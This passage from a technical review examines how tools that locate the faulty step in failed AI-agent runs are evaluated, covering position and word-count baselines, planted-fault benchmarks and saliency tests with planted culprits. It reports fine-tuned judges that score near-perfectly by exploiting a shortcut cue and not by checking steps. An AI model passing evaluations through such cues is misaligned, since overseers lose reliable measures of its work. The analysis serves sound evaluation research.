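Features other than position can also predict a label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) measured how often simple predictors found the labelled step when given only a restricted part of each transcript. On Who&When Pro, the benchmark of inserted faults, a rule that names the last step or the one before it, whichever suits the agent system, was right in 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs. Its accuracy ranged from 78.8% for MathChat, a mathematics system, to nearly zero for two other systems. The 90.86% accuracy that Duan and colleagues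 reported on the same benchmark is therefore about 39 points higher than the rule's overall accuracy.

Xu and Gao's second restricted input was the text of one step at a time. They trained a logistic regression on word counts, scored each step separately and picked the one with the highest score. This method found the fault in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. It also found the fault in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs, using only the agent's written reasoning. Deleting the most obvious repeated phrases from the ALFAgent runs lowered accuracy only to 98.4%.

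This kind of classifier can't compare steps. In the Lyon run, a reader needs step 2 to see that the account number at step 3 might be the wrong one. So a tool can score near-perfectly on these benchmarks without the checking that the Lyon failure requires. Xu and Gao couldn't determine whether the faulty steps state their mistakes plainly or carry traces of how someone inserted them.

ALFAgent also has a cue that can be used without reading the text. The benchmark inserts faults in a way that makes the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, so naming the last step with any reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 runs. To test which judges relied on this cue, Xu and Gao had a language model write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every later step, which extended the reasoning to the end of the run without moving the fault. Each fine-tuned judge below learned from the step labels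 of other tasks, in two separate training runs.

| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Word-count classifier | 100% | 91.0% |

The word-count classifier can't detect where the reasoning stops, so its 9-point loss gives a rough idea of how much the added text alone lowers a score. The smaller fine-tuned judge lost nearly all of its score, even though its score on the original runs was indistinguishable from that of a judge that had actually checked each step.

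At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' earlier correct answers moved to the new end of the reasoning, and most of the answers that became wrong moved to other late steps. Checking only whether answers follow the cue to its new place would have missed these judges' reliance on it, so the drop in accuracy matters more. A probe trained on the same labels could learn the same cue, because the hidden state at a step can easily encode whether the agent wrote any reasoning there.

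### Hidden states against simple rules

Xu and Gao tested a probe on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted faults with failures the agents produced themselves. The probe, trained on step labels, reads the hidden states of Qwen3-8B as that model processes a run. In 163 failed runs, it found the labelled step 62.0% of the time. Accuracy was 60.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro judging from the text, 50.3% for the word-count classifier, and 25.8% for always naming the fourth turn.

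Xu and Gao then measured what they call residual accuracy, which is accuracy on only the 121 runs that the fourth-turn rule got wrong. The probe and DeepSeek both scored 57.9% there, so the probe's small overall lead came entirely from runs that the fourth-turn rule also got right. The word-count classifier scored 44.6%, which suggests that the hidden states contributed more than position and the words of a single turn.

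That advantage depends heavily on the kind of failure. The probe found 77.8% of the inserted faults but only 30.9% of the natural ones, where DeepSeek found 54.5%. (Every coding failure in the test was an inserted one, so part of this difference may come from the type of task.)

Residual accuracy can flatter a tool if nobody also counts what it loses. If $G$ is the share of runs that only the tool gets right and $L$ is the share that only the simple rule gets right, then

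$$\text{Acc}(\text{tool}) - \text{Acc}(\text{rule}) = G - L$$

In 168 runs of an agent that answers questions about videos, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 faults before the last step, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it missed 39 faults at the last step, so naming the last step every time would have been 7.1 points more accurate overall.

Some rules score well only because of the measure used. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored an F1 of 49.2%, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. But this rule named exactly the right set in only 1.5% of conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

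### Length and other cheap features

Another obvious baseline is to blame the longest step, since long steps contain more that could be wrong. On the short Who&When runs, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that this picked the labelled step 19.05% of the time, compared with 12.10% for random choice. Blaming the shortest step did worse than chance on every dataset they tried.

Combining such features works much better. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a set of small decision trees on each step's position, length and novelty, along with signs of disagreement between agents and signs of an error. The trees train in seconds on an ordinary processor and use no language model.

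| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| Decision trees on cheap features | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| AgenTracer-8B, a model trained to find faults | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge | 38.8% | 19.0% |

As Cha and colleagues acknowledge, the trees had the advantage of training on step labels from other Who&When runs, while AgenTracer trained on a different collection and Claude had no training for the task. The trees also use content, because their novelty and error signals come from the text. Their score is still a sensible minimum for any tool that reads hidden states and has used step labels. SOAP scored higher (47.6% and 34.5%) with far fewer labels, though on different test runs.

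Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested whether SOAP's hidden-state score is just measuring length in another form by scaling every step's vector to the same size, which leaves only its direction. With the band of directions chosen again, the best direction-only version scored 35.45% on the short runs. SOAP's first stage alone scores 39.15% with the original vectors, so most of that signal doesn't come from vector size. Size matters more on the long runs, where ranking steps by vector size alone found 26.44% of the labelled steps, compared with 33.33% for the first stage.

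They also tested whether a preference for early steps could replace SOAP's second stage, which uses attention to move blame backwards. On the short runs, subtracting a penalty that grows with position from the first-stage scores gave 40.74%, compared with 47.62% with attention. Taking the earliest of the five highest-scored steps gave 21.16%. On CORRECT-Error, a much larger benchmark of 2,226 runs, the position penalty scored 61.62%, attention 61.78%, and no correction 61.38%. The evidence that attention does more than shift blame earlier therefore comes from the smaller dataset.

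### Is position fair evidence?

A step's position may be real evidence. If an agent usually goes wrong early, a tool that favours early steps is using a fact about that agent. Xu and Gao provide some support for this. In 320 natural failures from AFTraj, without inserted errors, always blaming one fixed turn was right 34.4% of the time. A classifier given only a turn's role, position, length and two formatting markers reached 63.1%, slightly more than one given the words (58.1%).

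This reply is largely right for debugging. An engineer who knows that a quarter of an agent's failures start at step 2 should read step 2 first, and a tool that combines this knowledge with the transcript will be more useful than one that uses the transcript alone.

However, the pattern may not hold for another agent. Naagarajan and Streif found that, on the same airline tasks, always blaming the last step was right 88% of the time for one Llama agent and 15% of the time for a Qwen agent. A tool that learned from the Llama agent to blame the last step would mislead an engineer working on the Qwen agent, and outcome labels alone wouldn't reveal the change. Blaming the same position in every run also can't show the engineer what was different about a particular run.

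The reply is much weaker as a defence of a claim about a model's internals. Hidden states carry information about position, length and wording, so a probe could match the second-step rule by recognizing second steps. To show that the internals contributed something, the probe has to beat the best position rule, the easily computed structural features and a classifier that reads the words. Even then, the result shows only that the hidden states contain useful information about where the fault is, not that the model used that information or that the tool correctly identified why the agent acted as it did.

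A low lift also doesn't prove that a tool is unfaithful to the outcome scorer it explains. In the customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716 by counting steps alone, compared with 0.787 using activation distance. A scorer trained on such runs may well rely on length, and a faithful tool would then give high scores to late steps, where the length of the run becomes apparent.

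Computing lift requires step labels, but a team without any can still count how often its tool blames each position. Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of 748 runs of a second video agent. It scored 53.6%, and always naming the last step would have scored 53.5%. The count alone would have shown that the judge behaved almost exactly like a position rule. An even spread of answers would have been less informative, because random guesses are spread out too.

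## What does planting a known culprit prove about a saliency method?

A team without step labels can make some of its own by planting a culprit in a known place and checking whether the tool finds it. Researchers have long done this with saliency methods, which score the pixels of a picture or the words of a text. (Raff and Holt's bait, by contrast, tests the scorer itself.)

Planting a known culprit tests a saliency method only if the scorer relies on the planted culprit, so that has to be shown before a hit or a miss can be interpreted. Suppose an engineer adds the line "cache refreshed" to one step of every failed run, and the saliency method gives that step a low score. The method may be wrong, or the scorer may have ignored the line because retries already predicted failure well enough. In the second case, the low score is correct.

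### Scrambling the labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, force the model to use the plant by making everything else uninformative. For pictures in two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so nothing in the original pictures predicts them.
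2. Change the pictures according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every picture now labelled positive.
3. Train a network on the result. Without the watermark its expected accuracy is at most $r$ (or $1-r$, if that is larger), so a network that does much better must be using the watermark.
4. Measure how much of the attribution falls on the changed region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

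where $s_i$ is the attribution score of pixel $i$. The region has to include every place where a change could have appeared. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognize the second class by its empty top edge, and a tool that highlights the empty edge is right.

Zhou and colleagues changed pictures of easily confused bird species in five ways: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. With random labels, 70 of their 100 networks reached more than 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution for those networks should have fallen on the changed region, but none of the five saliency methods consistently put it there. The best was SHAP, which estimates what each part of the input contributes when combined with different sets of other parts. On average, it put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the picture. SHAP was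 more reliable for watermarks than for the other changes, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

The researchers also tested attention weights on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. A likely reason is that the network's hidden state for a noun contains information about the article before it, just as the hidden states at step 8 of a transcript reflect step 3.

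In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label, and those in the second half were decoys. Over 11 training runs, the predictive articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, even though the first network had focused its attention on them. A test of this kind therefore needs more than one trained scorer.

### How much blame should the plant get?

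To apply the method to agents, an engineer could take ten-step runs, keep each outcome label with probability 0.6, and pick one step at random in each run. The engineer would then add the line "cache refreshed" to that step if the new label is "failed" and "cache unchanged" if it is "succeeded". Both classes need a line because, if only failed runs had one, the evidence for success would be its absence, which isn't located at any particular step.

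Suppose that half the runs have each label and that the engineer measures these accuracies:

| What the scorer can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The original steps only | 60% |
| The planted line only | 95% |
| Both | 95% |

The second figure comes from training another scorer on the same scrambled labels without the planted lines. The gap between 60% and 95% shows that the first scorer uses those lines.

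To work out the share of blame that the plant deserves, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It averages what the plant adds when it comes first and what it adds when the original steps are already there:

$$v_{\text{plant}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.95 - 0.50) + (0.95 - 0.60)\big] = 0.40$$

$$v_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.60 - 0.50) + (0.95 - 0.95)\big] = 0.05$$

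The planted step should get 0.40/0.45, or 89% of the attribution. A tool that spread its scores evenly over the ten steps would give it 10%. With completely random labels, the original steps would add nothing, and the planted step's share would rise to 100%.

Random labels are a better test, because the 89% depends on accepting the Shapley value as the right way to divide credit. Zhou and colleagues note that there is no standard way to divide it once the original content is partly informative. When they raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as the theory predicts, but even SHAP didn't follow the prediction for the other kinds of change.

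### Planting words without destroying the task

Scrambling every label destroys the original task, and a tool may behave differently on a scorer that has learned something real. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the task and added planted examples. They copied some of the texts from collections of film reviews and online comments, inserted made-up marker words into the copies, and labelled the copies according to the markers. The copies enlarged each collection by 20%.

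Two checks show that a network trained on the mixed data uses the markers. It must score close to 100% on new texts whose labels depend only on the markers. A network trained on the original data must score at chance on the same texts, which shows that nothing else in them reveals the label. The mixed-data networks scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed.

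In the simplest case, the planted culprit was a single word. In a harder case, the word affected the label only if a second word was also present, and in another, the order of two words decided the label. The table gives precision for short film reviews, which is the share of top-ranked words that were planted. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text word by word.

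| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

When the planted culprit is an ordered pair, the size of the gradient ranks first for BERT and last for the LSTM, while gradient times input ranks joint last for BERT and first for the LSTM. So a tool that passes on one scorer needs to be tested again on another, even with the same plant.

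Small settings mattered almost as much. The figures above for integrated gradients use all zeros as the uninformative text. Using BERT's own placeholder for a hidden word instead raised precision on single words from 0.29 to 0.71. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their overall size cut the best method's precision from 0.99 to about 0.4. These results come from one training run per network, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

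The checks don't show that the network uses both words in the plant that requires two. Every planted test text contains both words, so a network that ignored the second one could still score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by scattering single markers through ordinary training texts, but removing one word at a time from the test texts would have directly checked whether the network needed both.

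The harder planted culprits are closer to what an engineer needs, because the mistake in the Lyon run is visible only when you read steps 2 and 3 together. A tool that finds a suspicious phrase in one step may still miss a mismatch between two steps, just as the LSTM's gradients found single words but usually only one word of a pair.

### Splicing inputs together

Splicing needs no special training data. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained networks on ordinary documents, then shuffled sentences from the test documents and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. The network classified each hybrid, and a saliency method picked the word most relevant to the predicted class. The method scored a hit if that word came from a document of that class.

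On posts from 20 newsgroups, a random word was a hit about 20% of the time. On restaurant and shop reviews, which are either positive or negative, it was a hit almost 70% of the time, because the predicted class usually had the most sentences. A method therefore needs a much higher score on the reviews to show that it does better than chance. With the LSTM, the gradient's size scored 67% on the reviews, slightly below a random word.

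Poerner and colleagues also ran a test in which the network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The method should point to the verb's subject, which may be many words back. The table covers three of the methods they tested. Relevance propagation passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing it according to what each unit contributed. LIMSSE, their own method, is a version of LIME that uses stretches of up to six words.

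| Method | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional network | Subject of the verb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 25% | 79% | 63% |
| Relevance propagation | 79% | 89% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 83% | 89% | 67% |
| Random word | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66% |

LIMSSE was the best method overall on hybrid documents, but it was barely better at finding a verb's subject than always naming the last word. Poerner and colleagues expected this, since LIMSSE can't detect a dependency longer than the stretches of text it samples. The hybrid documents didn't reveal this weakness because each of their sentences is evidence on its own, which isn't true of most steps in a transcript.

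The equivalent for pictures is the grid pointing game. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, put nine pictures of different classes in a 3×3 grid and used each method to explain one class at a time. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the right picture, so random attribution scores 1/9. They used only pictures that the network classified confidently on their own, because a picture it can't recognize gives the method no evidence to locate. The outputs of their own networks break down exactly into contributions from each pixel, and maps of these contributions scored higher than any other saliency method they tried on those networks.

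The grid test assumes that only the right picture raises the score for its class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports that this assumption can fail. When a grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog can raise the network's score for the first breed, so a tool that highlights both dogs may be describing the network correctly.

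They removed the ambiguity by processing each picture separately and giving it its own classifier, so the other pictures could not affect the result. They also put a second picture of the same class in the opposite corner. This changed the ranking of the methods. Grad-CAM, a successor to class activation mapping that weights the map by gradients, had done well on ordinary grids but now highlighted both pictures of that class, although only one could affect the result. Simple gradient methods, which had scattered their attribution across ordinary grids, became nearly perfect.

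That near-perfect score is weak evidence of a good method, because a gradient is zero by definition for an input that can't affect the output. The disconnected grid is better for catching methods that blame such inputs than for ranking the methods that pass. Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from applying it to a late layer, and that integrated gradients did about as well at the same layer. Tools that score transcript steps from different layers also need to be compared at the same layer.

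To test systems that detect when a sound occurs, researchers mix isolated recordings, such as an alarm or a dog's bark, into background noise at times they choose. Because they know exactly when each added sound starts and ends, they can score the timing of a system that learned only from labels such as "alarm sounds". These synthetic soundscapes are closer to a transcript than a grid of pictures is, because the target is a segment of an ordered recording. But adding an alarm doesn't change the traffic noise that follows it, whereas an agent reacts to what has just happened.

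### Does the network use the whole plant?

High accuracy shows that a network uses some part of the planted signal, but not that it uses all of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near an edge, and the other had circles in the centre and near the opposite edge. The network classified both correctly. When they showed it each object separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but the central ones only half the time, so it had ignored the centre. A tool that accurately highlighted only the edge object would be marked wrong for missing the central one.

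Two training pictures are an extreme case, but the objection also applies to larger datasets. It affects some measures more than others. If the network in Zhou and colleagues' design uses only part of the changed region, a tool's failure to highlight the whole region doesn't show that the tool is wrong, but attribution outside the region is still a mistake.

*AttributionLab* avoids the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of several chosen colours and reports which colour is most common. To detect a colour, it computes

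$$C = \text{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches exactly and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Three matches give 1 and anything less gives 0. Every pixel of the chosen colours therefore matters, and all of them matter equally.

Several popular methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated gradients failed when the picture it used as an uninformative baseline was pure black and passed when that picture had the true background colour, an almost black grey. LIME failed with one way of dividing the picture into regions and passed with another. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often couldn't tell whether they counted for or against the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues present this as a test that can rule out a method but can't certify one, since a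 hand-built network differs from a trained one. None of their networks is a transformer, the type most agents run on.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Every plant comes with a "right answer", but it may answer either of two questions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the question of which features in the data determine the true label from the question of which features affect the model's prediction, including any that it shouldn't be using. For the Lyon run, the answers are again step 3 for the first question and probably a retry for the second.

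*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) connects a similar distinction to the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs the truth about the model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs the truth about the data. An engineer debugging an agent is more like the biologist, even though most saliency methods are designed to describe the model.

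Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose the model and measure its answer directly, by removing one component $S_j$ of the input $x$ and recording how much the output $f$ changes:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

They start from computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings and a beak. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing doesn't give the model an unfamiliar kind of input. To get data ordered in time, they trace each bird's outline and record its distance from the centre, so a wing becomes a segment of a sequence. The test is still valid even though their sequence classifier was mediocre, with an F1 of 0.63, because the ground truth describes what the classifier does, including when it misclassifies a bird.

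*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) takes its ground truth from the data. The researchers placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not predict the class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers assumed that the networks used the shape. That assumption seems safe for rejecting a map that highlights the background, but a network might recognize a triangle from one corner, so a map that covers only that corner could be faithful.

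The paper used the known shapes mainly to check proxy scores, which rate a map without any labels. Its own composite score, ARCC, agreed best with the true shapes. Average Drop, a widely used score based on how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted parts, agreed least.

### Plants in transcripts

The scrambled-label design works almost unchanged on agent runs, as in the "cache refreshed" example. It needs no step labels, and an engineer can repeat it with several scorers of the type that the real tool explains. Because the engineer knows where the planted line is, they can also count how often the tool gives its highest score one or two steps too late. This may happen regularly, since hidden states after the planted step still carry information about the line.

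Passing this test proves that the saliency method is faithful to the scorer. It is little evidence that the method can find the decisive step, because the planted line has no consequences. The engineer adds it after the run is over, so the agent never reacts to it, whereas the wrong account number in the Lyon run led to an error message and five retries. The engineer could also plant symptoms by adding a second line to later steps of the same runs. But the second line would predict the label just as well as the first, so there would be no guarantee which one the scorer used. A plant is valid only if we know the scorer relies on it, so the test has to leave out downstream contamination.

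Splicing single steps from failed runs into successful ones would give unlimited labels without manual annotation, but many of them would be wrong. A sentence from a newsgroup post about hockey usually has something to do with hockey, whereas most steps of a failed run may be faultless. For example, if the plan from step 1 of the Lyon run were spliced into a successful run, it would be labeled the culprit.

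Splicing also breaks the causal order of the transcript. The steps after the splice respond to the replaced step, and the inserted step may mention a shop or a file that appears nowhere else. A tool that scores steps by how unusual they are could easily find the splice without recognizing any mistake. Its accuracy would then be much higher on spliced runs than on real failures.

Joining whole runs avoids both problems. An engineer could join nine successful runs and one failed run, check that the scorer classifies each correctly on its own, and see whether the tool's highest score falls in the failed one. If the runs are equally long, a step picked at random would fall there 10% of the time. Each run keeps its own order, and the outcome labels are enough to identify the failed run. As with the two dogs, one run could affect how the scorer responds to the next, so it is safer to process the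 runs separately and combine their scores at the end. The test shows only whether the tool can find the right run, which is far easier than finding the right step within it.

Nobody can set a language model's weights by hand to recognize a wrong account number, but an engineer can control which hidden states the scorer reads. If the scorer reads only the hidden states from steps 1 to 5, and the language model processes text from left to right, steps 6 to 10 cannot affect the prediction. A tool that blames step 8 for that prediction must be wrong about the scorer. Like the disconnected grid, this test catches a tool that blames a step that could not have mattered, but it doesn't show which of the first five steps deserves the blame.

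For a planted fault to affect the rest of the run, the evaluator has to insert it while the agent is still running, so that the agent generates the steps that follow.

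## Do faults planted in transcripts stand in for natural ones?

To plant a fault with real consequences, an engineer starts from a successful run. Suppose that in one version of the Lyon run, the agent queried the right account at step 3 and reported 41 orders. The engineer replays steps 1 and 2 exactly, makes the agent use the wrong account number at step 3, and lets it continue on its own. If the agent now reports that no orders went to Lyon, the engineer keeps the run and labels step 3 as the cause of the failure. If the agent corrects the mistake and still reports 41, the engineer discards the run. This filter, called the flip rule, keeps a planted fault only if it turns success into failure.

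### How benchmarks plant faults

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs built from 26 benchmarks, in text, images and video. Its builders replay the successful opening of a run exactly before planting a fault. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions stored tool results and checks on browser replays, which matter because a live website can change between runs. According to Xu and Gao, the builders plant a fault by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the agent then resumes. The faults cover 18 error modes, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReCast* that the builders kept only the faults that flipped the outcome. Most of the text runs are short, and the coding runs have only three steps.

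In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in successful runs, and in failed runs they replaced actions with corrected ones to find the decisive step. The earlier version (2025) reports more than 2,000 labelled runs across six agent frameworks and six datasets. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these runs to find faults.

*Aegis* (2025) starts from runs in which an agent succeeds with its randomness switched off, so the success is repeatable. It then plants errors according to a plan, which can target several agents at once, and labels the run with every agent and error type in the plan. CORRECT-Error also contains planted errors, but each run is labelled with one agent and one step.

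### What the flip rule proves

Annotators of natural failures have no guaranteed correct action to substitute, as Yeh and colleagues objected, but a planted run comes with one, because the original action led to success. If $\tau$ is the original run and $\tau'$ is the run with a fault at step $t$, then

$$Z(\tau') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau) = 0$$

where $Z$ is 1 for failure. Putting the original action back at step $t$ turns the failure into a success, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the transcript.

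Labeling the planted step as the decisive one can still be wrong if the successful run contained a mistake that the agent later repaired. If the agent chose a bad account at step 2 and corrected it at step 5, a fault planted at step 5 could undo the repair, and the decisive step would arguably be step 2.

The other problem is chance. Agents usually behave a little differently each time, so a run can fail after an edit that did no harm. Let $q$ be the share of edits that are harmful, $f$ the chance of failure after a harmful edit, and $b$ the chance of failure after a harmless one. The share of kept runs with a wrong label is

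$$\frac{(1-q)\,b}{(1-q)\,b + q f}$$

If half the edits are harmful, 90% of those lead to failure, and the agent fails 20% of the time anyway, 18% of the labels are wrong. Switching off the randomness, as in *Aegis*, only partly helps. The original run will repeat, but even a harmless rewording changes what the model reads next and may change what it does.

Another problem with *Aegis* is that when a plan contains several errors, the label lists all of them, although one may have been enough to cause the failure and another may have had no effect.

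### Failures that the rule leaves out

Faults can only be planted in successful runs, so the benchmark can't include tasks that the agent never solves. This is probably the largest gap, since many natural failures happen on hard tasks. Every step before a planted fault also comes from a run that went well, whereas a natural failure on a hard task may contain half a dozen doubtful steps that a tool has to choose among.

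Compound errors are often missing too, because a benchmark that plants one fault at a time can't include failures that need two. If a checker would normally catch an agent's slip, planting only the slip leaves the outcome unchanged, and so does planting only a careless check. The flip rule discards both, although together they would have caused a failure. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in coding runs that an agent had solved, after replaying each run as a control. Two faults together flipped 81.0% of runs, more than either did alone.

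Omissions pose a different problem, because a step that never happened has no number. Suppose the Lyon agent should have asked the shop owner which account was right. An engineer could plant this fault by deleting such a question from a successful run, but would then have to label a neighbouring step instead. Wang and colleagues found that when they removed content from a run, a language model reading it tended to blame the next message. Whether that answer counts as wrong depends on which neighbouring step the convention is to label.

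Planted benchmarks contain few of the faults that the agent usually repairs. This doesn't necessarily distort them, because repaired mistakes don't produce natural failures either. Suppose an engineer plants 100 wrong account numbers, of which the agent repairs 80, and 100 false final answers, which it never gets a chance to repair. The benchmark ends up with 20 failures of the first kind and 100 of the second. The distortion comes from planting the two faults equally often when the agent may make one far more often than the other.

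*When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching documents, uses the runs that recover from a planted fault to measure resilience and scores fault-finding only on the runs that still fail. This is sensible, because counting recovered runs as missed diagnoses would confuse the agent's ability to recover with the ability to find the fault. The study also groups planted faults by the question they came from when it calculates margins of error, because faults planted in copies of the same run are not independent tests.

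### Can a reader tell that a fault was planted?

Planted faults do reproduce one difficulty of natural ones. In ALFAgent, the text-game system in *Who&When Pro*, each run has 30 steps and the agent keeps acting after the fault. When GPT-4.1 blamed the wrong step there, it named a later one in 87 of 128 cases, and those late answers came typically eight steps after the fault. That looks like downstream contamination, which a line added to a finished transcript can't produce. (Wrong guesses scattered over 30 steps would also often land late, so the figure is suggestive only.)

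Elsewhere in the benchmark, contamination has little opportunity to develop. Of the 3,276 runs from smolagents, the largest text system, 1,707 have the fault at the last step, so there is no later step that could look worse.

Some of the planted text also reads like a reply to the hidden instruction. Xu and Gao found that in 46 of the 53 ALFAgent runs with a planted loop, the agent's reasoning at the faulty step begins with the words "Repetitive loop". In the other seven, the fault is at step 1, where there is nothing to repeat, and the reasoning begins "No prior actions to repeat". An agent that was really stuck would be unlikely to write either phrase.

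In smolagents, the faulty steps can be recognized by their format. Of the 8,013 steps before the faults, 3,593 put code in a marked block within the reasoning, but none of the 3,276 faulty steps do. Removing all the code from the reasoning didn't hide the faults, and the word-count classifier became slightly more accurate, at 96.2%. Rewording didn't hide the faults in ALFAgent either. A second model paraphrased the faulty steps without being told which they were, and the classifier still picked out 273 of 285.

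This could mean that the faulty steps state their mistakes openly. In one ALFAgent step, the agent argues that a CD will do because a cellphone is "functionally the same kind" of device, and a careful reader can object to that without seeing any other step. But openly stated mistakes would also be a problem, because the wrong query in the Lyon run is not an openly stated mistake.

Having the agent's own model write the fault may not solve this. *Who&When Pro* already does so by putting the instruction to make a mistake in the agent's prompt, but a model instructed to make a mistake seems to write differently from one that makes a mistake without being instructed to.

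AFTraj allows a direct comparison because it includes both planted and natural failures. On the 108 planted failures in its test set, the word-count classifier found the faulty turn 65.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 found it 48.1% of the time. On the 55 natural failures, the classifier fell to 20.0% and GPT-4.1 rose to 54.5%. The two methods tie overall only because two thirds of the failures are planted. The ranking at the top also depends on the mixture, because the hidden-state probe beats DeepSeek V4 Pro only if planted failures make up more than 63% of the total.

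Part of the gap between planted and natural failures may come from the type of task, because all the coding failures are planted. On web and question-answering tasks alone, it shrinks from 46.9 points to 8.5 for the probe and from 45.7 to 12.5 for the classifier. With only 68 runs, neither remaining gap is statistically clear.

Xu and Gao therefore repeated the comparison on 468 failures of that type. A classifier that used the words scored 64.2% on the planted failures, and one that used only features such as position and length scored 44.6%. Using the words gave no such advantage on the natural failures. So planted faults seem to have recognizable wording, even when the type of task is the same.

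The natural labels in AFTraj are also somewhat suspect because several language models proposed and verified them, as Jin and colleagues explain. GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures, perhaps partly because it shares tendencies with the models that made the labels.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults can be used to train a tool or to test one, and the evidence for training is better. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network entirely on artificial failures. They gave a language model a failed run, the question, the right answer and the list of agents, and asked it to write a new run with a different root cause. This produced 1,564 training runs for the short part of Who&When and 2,604 for the long part. The model that wrote each run also supplied its label. These labels are weaker than those from the flip rule because no agent acted out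 the new runs.

Even so, StepFinder found 29.6% of the human-labelled steps in the short runs and 23.0% in the long ones, while random choice found 15.1% and 4.6%. The best GPT-4o judge in the same comparison scored 20.1% and 7.5%. StepFinder is built to favour early steps, which could explain some of this result, but removing that bias lowered its score by less than three points on either set of runs.

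Later tests were less favourable.

| StepFinder's training runs | Tested by | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | Zhu and colleagues | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| Written by a language model | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Natural failures | Jin and colleagues | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The differences between the first two rows may come from tuning. Zhu and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each part of Who&When. They also reported different versions of the tool as best on different accuracy measures, which suggests that they used scores on Who&When itself to choose them. The last row is more encouraging for planted faults than it looks, because training on natural failures didn't beat the original result. But the three groups used different set-ups, so we can't tell from the table which kind of training run is better.

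The 8-billion-parameter model trained on *AgenTracer*'s runs is a second example. Cha and colleagues found that it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the natural failures in Who&When, so it evidently learned something from artificial failures that applies to real ones.

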